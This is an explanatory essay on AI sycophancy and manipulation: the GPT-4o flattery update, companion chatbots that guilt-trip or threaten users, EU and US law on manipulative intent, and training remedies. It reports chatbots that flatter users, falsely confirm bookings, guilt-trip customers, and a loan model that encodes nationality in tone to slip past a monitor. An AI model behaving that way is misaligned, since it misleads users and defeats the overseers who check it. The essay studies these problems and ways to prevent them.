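The best-documented real case is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

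OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how adding a reasonable signal can do this. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply takes the lead once thumbs-up exceeds a third of the total, even though both signals still measure the same things.

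OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought that each change might have contributed. In its first, simpler account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that teams that examined the update had reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This makes user feedback the most likely cause, but OpenAI's accounts don't compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without that feedback.

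Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and the A/B test than to the experts' unease, and released the model.

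The A/B test acted as another round of selection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of the standout version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily when they used it. A model trained partly on approval was therefore also selected for approval and return visits, and neither stage separated helpful replies from flattering ones.

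The two accounts differ on what the experts told the company. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal tests.

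The degree of fault depends on what the people who approved the release had heard. If they had heard only that the tone was odd, the natural criticism is negligence, because they had failed to test for a fault that their own rules named and that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for in 2022. If they had heard that the model was sycophantic and released it because its numbers were good, the case for recklessness is stronger. Even then, a critic would have to show that they saw a risk of serious harm and not just of annoying people.

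OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It monitored the model for two days, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This suggests that the company did not want the flattery, at least in that form. However, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update and the company also had commercial reasons to withdraw it, which weakens this evidence.

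OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is more relevant to continued deployment. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a late March update known as GG, and report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. From the end of April, OpenAI was therefore knowingly running a model that its chief executive had called too sycophantic. It was also speeding up work on tests for sycophancy, and anyone calling its decision reckless would have to show that the gains didn't justify the risk.

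In August, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, which was less validating. It then estimated that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, but it does mean the company knew that a large number of vulnerable people were using its product. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Although this was a target for use rather than flattery, OpenAI had reason to expect after April that pursuing it could bring some of the flattery back.

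Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had raised concerns years before ChatGPT existed, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Some colleagues disagreed, arguing that adults should be free to do as they liked. Her account shows that people at OpenAI knew of the general danger, but it doesn't show that anyone predicted what this update would do.

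The episode is good evidence that rewarding users' approval can produce flattery that the builder's own rules discourage. It shows almost nothing about whether GPT-4o intended anything. To find out, researchers would have needed a test such as guaranteeing the model a thumbs-up and checking whether the flattery stopped.

### Guessing at intent from outside

Few users can see a company's internal messages, so they have to guess why a chatbot behaves as it does. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. Some users called sycophancy a by-product of training on human ratings. Many thought it was a deliberate decision to keep people engaged, and others blamed users for rewarding it.

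One user supported the business explanation by citing GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, which included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". This is better evidence than most outsiders have, but it is ambiguous, because someone can match a friend's tone while telling her that her plan is terrible. The instruction shows that OpenAI wanted conversation to feel natural, and the model's tendency to agree with users may have come from training.

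More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. In the GPT-4o episode, sycophancy seems to have been a by-product of training, and releasing the model was a business decision based partly on how much users liked it.

People seem to infer intent from how deliberate a reply looks. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios and asked who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it gave academic references that seemed to be made up, 11 blamed the company and 13 the model. A fake licence looks more deliberate than a fake reference, which looks like a malfunction, but a model could produce either by imitating text it had learned from. These answers are therefore better evidence of how people think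 about blame than of where the behaviour came from. Shi and colleagues sensibly leave the developer's intent open in their definition of manipulative patterns.

Companion apps are an even harder case. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

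Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companies designed these systems to hold on to users, and connect this with the profit that companies make when users invest in a relationship. The profit motive is real, but at least four histories could produce the same threat:

- The company instructed the companion to resist goodbyes.
- The company rewarded it for longer conversations or returning users, and training found that desperation worked.
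- The model had learned from fiction in which desperate lovers make such threats.
- The user had customised a clingy character, as some apps allow.

How much the company would be at fault depends on which case applies, and nobody can tell that from a screenshot. Investigators could tell from the company's instructions, the reward it used, its A/B test results and a copy of the model from before reward training. Outsiders rarely see any of these unless a court or regulator demands them or employees disclose them. But once a user has reported such a threat to the company, its origin matters less, because the company then knows about it.

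### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, in Article 5(1)(a). The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its wording combines several conditions:

- **"the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use"** of an AI system. The ban covers both the company that sells a system and the one that runs it. Because it includes use, it can apply long after the launch.
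- **"subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"**. The system must deploy at least one of these. An image that flashes by too fast to notice would be subliminal.
- **"with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour"** of a person or group. Either an aim or a result is enough.
- **"appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision"**. Changing someone's mind with good information doesn't count.
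- **"a decision that they would not have otherwise taken"**. This requires a comparison with what the person would have done without the technique.
- **"causes or is reasonably likely to cause"** significant harm, to that person or to others.

The second and third conditions are in tension, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. If "purposefully" refers to the builder, a company whose chatbot learned to manipulate by itself falls outside that part of the ban, however bad the effects. The words "or the effect" would then extend the ban only to a builder who meant to manipulate people but not to distort their behaviour, and it would be odd to write a law for that case.

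But the grammar allows another reading, because the AI system "deploys" the techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) adopt this reading in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. Writing about a June 2023 draft with nearly the same wording on this point, they proposed identifying purposeful manipulation through Carroll and colleagues' notions of incentive, intent and covertness. This reading would cover a chatbot whose builder was innocent, but a regulator would have to show what the chatbot was aiming at and would face the difficulties of testing for intent.

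The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but aren't binding, support a broad reading. Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, which could cover guilt trips. It adds that the provider need not intend to cause significant harm. It also warns against assuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee. A company would struggle to use this as a defence for behaviour its chatbot learned from the company's own reward, since the reward is part of how it built the system.

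In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to do so. It also recognises that a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it, which fits the experiments with training on thumbs-up ratings. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, which have final authority over what "purposefully" means.

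For many chatbots, the condition on harm will matter more than the one on purpose. If a cancellation chatbot guilt-trips a customer into paying for another month, the harm is probably not significant, so the ban may not apply whether or not the company planned it. A therapy chatbot that encourages a gambler to keep gambling could easily cause significant harm without anyone planning it.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, point out that the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so researchers can train a deceptive chatbot on simulated users to study it. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to test a manipulative version on some of its customers. Starace and colleagues propose grading deception research by the harm it could enable instead of by the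 researcher's motives, as laboratories grade work with dangerous microbes.

### Rules that need intent and rules that don't

Financial law shows the effect a requirement of intent can have. Suppose a bank rewards a trading program for profit. The program learns to place a large buy order for shares, which makes other traders think demand is rising. It then sells its own shares at the higher price and cancels the order. Nobody at the bank had thought of this tactic, which traders call spoofing.

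| Rule | State of mind required | Does it cover the program's trades? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures markets | Intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it | If the program traded futures, only if somebody at the bank, or the program, counts as having the intent |
| US ban on manipulative share trading | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell | Only if somebody counts as having the purpose |
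| UK civil ban on market manipulation | None for conduct likely to give false or misleading signals | Probably |
| UK crime of creating a misleading impression | Intent to create the impression | Probably not, until somebody at the bank finds out |
| US ban on deceiving consumers | None | Not a consumer case, but it would cover a shop's chatbot |

Requiring proof of intent protects honest traders from punishment for ordinary business. They often cancel orders because prices move, and a cancelled order looks the same whatever the reason for it. The British civil rule instead lets traders show that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. This seems better for programs that learn for themselves, because the bank can see the program's reward and records, while a regulator would otherwise have to prove an intention that perhaps nobody had.

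American consumer law does not require intent to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A chatbot that falsely tells a departing customer that jobs depend on her staying meets this test whether the company wrote the claim, the chatbot planned it or training selected it. Intent matters less here than in the share market, because the claim misleads her whatever its origin and honest businesses don't need to make it.

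A truthful guilt trip is harder for the FTC to act against. Telling a customer that the team will be sad to see her go isn't deceptive if it's true. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it would have to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. A customer can usually ignore the remark and cancel.

The FTC can do more than forbid a false statement. Chen and Hiniker describe its case against Match Group, a dating company that had sent people notifications suggesting that someone liked them, to get them to come back or subscribe. The resulting order restricted deceptive advertising and also required clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. Knowledge still matters when the FTC seeks fines. To fine a company for breaking one of its rules on deceptive practices, for instance, it must generally show that the company knew,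 or should fairly be taken to have known, that the practice was forbidden.

### Judging AI by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin would extend the approach of consumer law to AI in general. They argue that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might let companies escape liability by using a program where they would once have used a person. Where a law requires intention, they propose that courts presume the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. Where a person would be liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead hold the people who design and run the program to a standard of reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, as it does of a financial adviser who must put clients first, they would hold a company that uses AI to the higher standard too.

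Their argument depends on why the law considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made online threats had some awareness of their threatening nature, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

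They illustrate this with defamation. Suppose a chatbot lists crimes that a man never committed. They say the chatbot should be compared to a defectively designed product, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it lied or was a careless journalist. A court should ask whether the designers chose their training material carefully, tested for the problem, filtered out harmful statements and kept updating the system.

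For the cancellation chatbot, a court would compare the risks of the company's design with those of the alternatives. Rewarding the chatbot for keeping customers, without checking how it keeps them, creates an obvious risk that it will use guilt trips. Checking a sample of conversations for guilt trips would cost the company little. The company would probably lose, and the customer wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking.

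Gervais and Nay dispute the premise that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mental states, a view they attribute to Ayres and Balkin among others. They argue that legal intent has never depended simply on what goes on in a person's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind. Gervais and Nay therefore think that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and hold the people behind it responsible, without making the system a legal person.

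The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs, and both papers place the responsibility on people and companies. In practice, the approaches differ in the evidence courts would need. If courts presume that a program intended whatever was foreseeable, they don't need to know how it works. Gervais and Nay propose weighing several factors, so it could matter whether a system pursued a goal persistently and adapted to obstacles. Their approach would make better use of behavioural tests, but it would also make cases slower and give companies more to argue about.

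A more serious objection is that liability could make companies too cautious. A company that may have to pay for every careless falsehood could make its chatbot refuse to discuss real people at all. Ayres and Balkin consider the rights of people who want to hear what a chatbot says, and answer that the law doesn't normally protect a speaker more strongly for the listeners' sake. That is a fair point about free-speech doctrine, but it doesn't stop companies from being too cautious. How cautious they become depends on how sensibly courts decide what care is reasonable.

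A reasonable-care standard also leaves two problems. First, if training produces a tactic that no reasonable builder could have foreseen, the builder isn't negligent and the victim gets nothing. Strict liability would solve this, but Ayres and Balkin would use it only where the law already applies it to people. Second, a company that ordered its chatbot to exploit lonely people has done something worse than one that forgot to check whether its chatbot did so. Both can be made to pay compensation under an objective standard, but courts still need to consider intent and knowledge to decide who deserves punishment.

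A different approach, which *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, is to design AI agents to obey human laws. This doesn't entirely avoid the question of intent, because some laws forbid an act only when it is done with a particular intention. Before training an agent not to spoof a market, for example, a builder would have to decide what counts as the agent intending to cancel an order.

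American courts have begun to use the comparison with defective products. They traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made it hard to sue over its design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims about the app's design. The ruling came before any trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it didn't establish what the company knew. By November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits.

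In many American states, someone who sues over a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A company could therefore defend its chatbot by arguing that nobody knew how to train a useful one that manipulated people less. Whether that defence works depends on which training methods were available when the company built the chatbot and which became available while it kept it running.

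## Training methods that reduce the incentive to manipulate

A company that wants an honest cancellation chatbot has to change the reward, the data, the starting model or the training procedure, because wishing alone doesn't affect the optimiser. The remedies that researchers have tried do different things to the advantage that guilt gives the chatbot:

- Some remove the incentive, so that making a customer feel guilty no longer raises the reward.
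- Some hide it. A chatbot that gets credit only for the customer's next message, for example, can't learn that guilt today brings a renewal next month.
- Some leave the incentive in place but penalise guilt trips, or filter them out of the training data.

These remedies also fail in different ways. The chatbot may still guilt-trip people after the incentive is gone, because it has already learned to. A hidden incentive can reappear when somebody changes the training procedure. Penalties and filters work only on manipulation the company can detect, so they favour kinds that are hard to detect.

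Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from giving a system an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people sometimes change their minds after hearing a good argument. A penalty on every change would also discourage good arguments.

### Cutting the path through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive to manipulate. The builder first identifies a "delicate state", which is something the system must not benefit from changing. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it is hard to write a reward for having the right ones and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.

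Ordinary training scores an action by all its effects on the reward. A path-specific objective instead uses

the reward this action would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after a default action.

In a causal influence diagram, this removes the arrows from the system's decision to the delicate state, which also removes the instrumental control incentive on that state.

In the earlier invented example of the cancellation chatbot, the delicate state could be the customer's guilt, and the default action could be a plain, honest reply. The new objective would credit guilt-inducing replies with 30 customers in 100 instead of 45, and would still credit replies that fix the problem with 40. With the example's weakest drift penalty (b = 0.015), the best policy would fix the problem in 99.5% of replies and use guilt in fewer than 0.01%. About 38 customers in 100 would stay and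 be satisfied, compared with 25 when the company rewarded the chatbot for every customer kept.

A small example in the paper shows how the method differs from a ban. A program is trained to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the program can push him into a river. With ordinary training, it pushes him. If his position is the delicate state, the program evaluates the short way as though he were still standing there, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long way. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because the method lets it adapt to changes in the delicate state and only removes the incentive to cause them for its own benefit.

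The builder has to name the right states. A company that names guilt but forgets the customer's fear of losing her saved files leaves the chatbot free to exploit that fear. The company must also estimate how she would have reacted if she had felt less guilty, which it never observes. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone can't provide these estimates, so the builder needs a simulation or further assumptions.

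Removing the incentive to manipulate people can still leave a system changing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger's simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since winning loyalty through good service seemed fair. Interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy, but they still drifted because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless someone deliberately tries to change it.

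### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive by context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward now to make its environment easier later, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a rival because the learners compete to be copied. The method worked in their unit tests but not on their simulated news site.

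Even in the unit tests, learners still sacrificed present reward up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was frequent.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest why swapping failed on the news site. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has used before, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also become less alike as training goes on. When they repeated the experiment, swapping slowed learning at first, and readers' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up drifting more, so a builder who stopped the test early would have wrongly concluded that swapping worked.

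### Penalising changes in people

Recommenders can also shift what people want without any incentive to do so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore propose predicting these shifts before a recommender is deployed. They train a model of users on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under the new recommender.

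The builder then needs a baseline for how people's preferences ought to change, if at all. One option is a user's initial preferences, but a recommender that kept to those would act to prevent the user from developing new tastes. Another is the preferences the user would develop if shown random recommendations, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. But random recommendations also influence people, in ways that depend on what is in the catalogue. Ideally, the researchers would like to know how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available, but nobody can do that, so there is no data on it.

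They use both baselines. The new objective adds together the engagement that a recommendation earns from the user as she now is, the engagement it would have earned from her at the start, and the engagement it would have earned had she seen random recommendations. In a simulation, this changed a recommender trained on long-term engagement as follows:

| Engagement with the recommended items, judged by | Ordinary objective | Penalised objective |
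|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

By users' initial standards, the ordinary recommender's choices had no value. The penalty corrected this, but current engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider it slight.

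These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users' preferences changed. A real company would have to rely on a learned model of those changes. In another test, the learned model's estimates were too favourable to the ordinary recommender but still placed the penalised one above it. This suggests that such a model is more useful for comparing two recommenders than for deciding whether either is safe. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they did not test the method on real people.

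A company could adapt the idea to its cancellation chatbot by comparing customers' feelings and decisions with those of people who cancel through a plain web page. The comparison would detect guilt, but it would also count against the chatbot when the chatbot persuaded a customer to stay by fixing her problem, so someone would still have to decide which differences to penalise.

### Filtering the training data

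Williams and colleagues tried two more conventional remedies on their chatbots trained to get thumbs-up ratings. They first mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, but this did little to help the therapy chatbot's users, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. This is probably because the chatbot learned from the examples how to answer other questions, but was still rewarded for encouragement in its own conversations with susceptible users.

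They then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, screen each conversation before training. They tried four versions:

- The screening model received a general request to identify harmful behaviour, and the researchers discarded whatever it flagged.
- It received a written list of principles to apply.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation that scored above 2.
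- The researchers kept the flagged conversations and trained the chatbot to avoid them.

Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and using the 5-point scale together with training on flagged conversations didn't combine their benefits.

The booking chatbot shows how a filter can redirect manipulation. Screening stopped it from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. As an invented example, suppose users rate a false confirmation 9, a discouraging remark about the weather 7 and an honest report of the error 3. If a filter removes false confirmations, the weather remark becomes the highest-rated reply. The honest report would be rated highest only if the filter also caught the weather remark, but discouraging replies can be hard to catch because a single question about whether someone really wants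 to travel doesn't look harmful.

In therapy and politics, by contrast, the screening model removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that passed. If users rate a slightly encouraging reply above a neutral one, training can push the chatbot towards encouragement even without extreme examples.

### Waiting for the consequences

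A filter is meant to remove the worst effects of user ratings without changing the ratings themselves. The ratings would be better if users gave them later. A shopper who has just heard from a chatbot that a television has every feature she wants will probably be pleased with the chatbot, but she may feel differently once the television arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a chatbot gives advice, a second language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The chatbot can still raise the user's hopes, but it gains little by doing so if the outcome disappoints the user.

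In their main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose details only the chatbot could see. The researchers scored each purchase by whether it met the shopper's requirement:

- −1 if it didn't.
- 0 if she bought nothing.
- The price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, if it did.

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. In one example, it told a shopper who needed an 8K screen that two of three televisions had one, when neither did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told her that none of the three had one.

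The researchers then had 200 real people use one of the two chatbots, with these results:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The study provides better evidence than most remedies have, because real people made the choices. But it was an easy case, because the researchers told participants what to look for and a buyer soon discovers whether a television has an 8K screen. A gambler may not regret his therapy chatbot's encouragement for years, and if the chatbot has also taught him to blame his losses on bad luck, he may never rate it badly.

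The cancellation company could try a version of this without simulation by asking customers after a month whether they are glad they stayed. Rewarding the chatbot only when they say yes would favour fixing customers' problems over making them feel guilty. It would also give the chatbot an incentive to influence the answer, for instance by making customers feel that complaining would let the staff down.

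### Approving one step at a time

Later feedback gives a system credit for what happens after it acts, which can be a disadvantage if it learns to arrange the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

Their method replaces the second term:

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action.

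In one training method, an overseer judges how useful each action looks for the future, without seeing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but only from steps that make sense to the overseer. It has no incentive to set up a later trick.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

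With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass nationality on through its tone. For example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher each had $355 a year left after expenses, but the summary praised the Welsh teacher's finances and warned that the English teacher had very little to spare. The model trained on single steps had received the same rewards from the same monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance barely changed, while the ordinary model's dropped sharply.

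The ordinary model may not have learned to hide nationality from the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

The advantage disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the coded summaries returned. They cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback like Liang and colleagues'. They also acknowledge that their own method can't stop flattery within a single reply, the kind of problem hindsight feedback addresses. Their method leaves a system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful a step is.

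The right training method therefore depends on how the manipulation works. Having an overseer approve each step should help with the simulated recommender that polarised its users to gain clicks later, because the overseer would see little reason to approve posts that users rarely clicked. It would not prevent a guilt trip that immediately persuades a customer to stay. It could also fail if the company later chose between trained versions by how many customers each retained, because that choice would act as an outer optimisation loop.

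The method also keeps a system from discovering good strategies that look like mistakes, because the system learns only what its overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

### Telling the model what the training is for

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model what its builder wants, but models didn't reliably follow El and Zou's instructions to be truthful when the reward favoured something else.

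In inoculation prompting, the builder adds instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes them before anyone uses the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with answers to mathematics questions that are always in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answers in English once the instruction is removed, often still in capitals.

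They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. When a model learns by imitation, each example pushes up the score of the next word in proportion to

1 − the probability the model already gave that word.

Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 2% without the instruction and 95% with it (these numbers are invented). The instruction then reduces the training push toward that word from 0.98 to 0.05. Because the model can already predict Spanish from the instruction, training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't help it predict the capitals, so the model learns those as usual.

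The same technique reduced a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes express hostility to humanity. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but was much less malicious in other ways. A placebo instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect.

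They think this also explains an earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment when the training conversations give an educational reason for it. The code is just as insecure in both cases, so a stated purpose can affect what a system learns if it appears in the training data.

The builder does not have to mean the instruction, however. The builder did not want an evil assistant, but the instruction helped because it made the insecure code in the training examples more predictable to the model. A sincere statement that the builder wanted a kind assistant would not have had that effect.

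It is less clear whether this would help with manipulation learned from rewards. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method only on models that imitated examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes recontextualisation, which applies a related idea in reinforcement learning. For the cancellation chatbot, the company might tell it during training that using guilt is acceptable in this exercise, and then remove the permission. The company would hope that the chatbot learns to use guilt only when it has permission. But the instruction would also make guilt-inducing replies more common during training, and the reward would reinforce them.

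Wichers and colleagues list other limits. The builder must know which behaviour to name, so the method can't address tactics that nobody has thought of. Preliminary experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. One model trained this way cheated more than an ordinarily trained one when explicitly told to cheat.

The instruction must also produce the unwanted behaviour, and safety-trained models may refuse to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed, possibly for this reason. The researchers tried ten rewordings and found that asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" produced more of the behaviour.

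Two papers from 2026 propose refinements. *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds the instruction only to examples that may contain the unwanted trait, and trains on known good examples without it, so that the model also has examples of normal behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* labels training examples by how they will be evaluated, so that a model can learn how behaviour under weak feedback relates to behaviour under stricter oversight. Its two experiments were deliberately small.

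Some prompts can also still trigger the behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broader malicious behaviour, although that instruction had not appeared in training and didn't ask for malice. They could not fully explain this. A chatbot that learned to guilt-trip users only with permission might pass all its builder's tests, then start guilt-tripping customers when a business that licensed it added an instruction to keep cancellations down.
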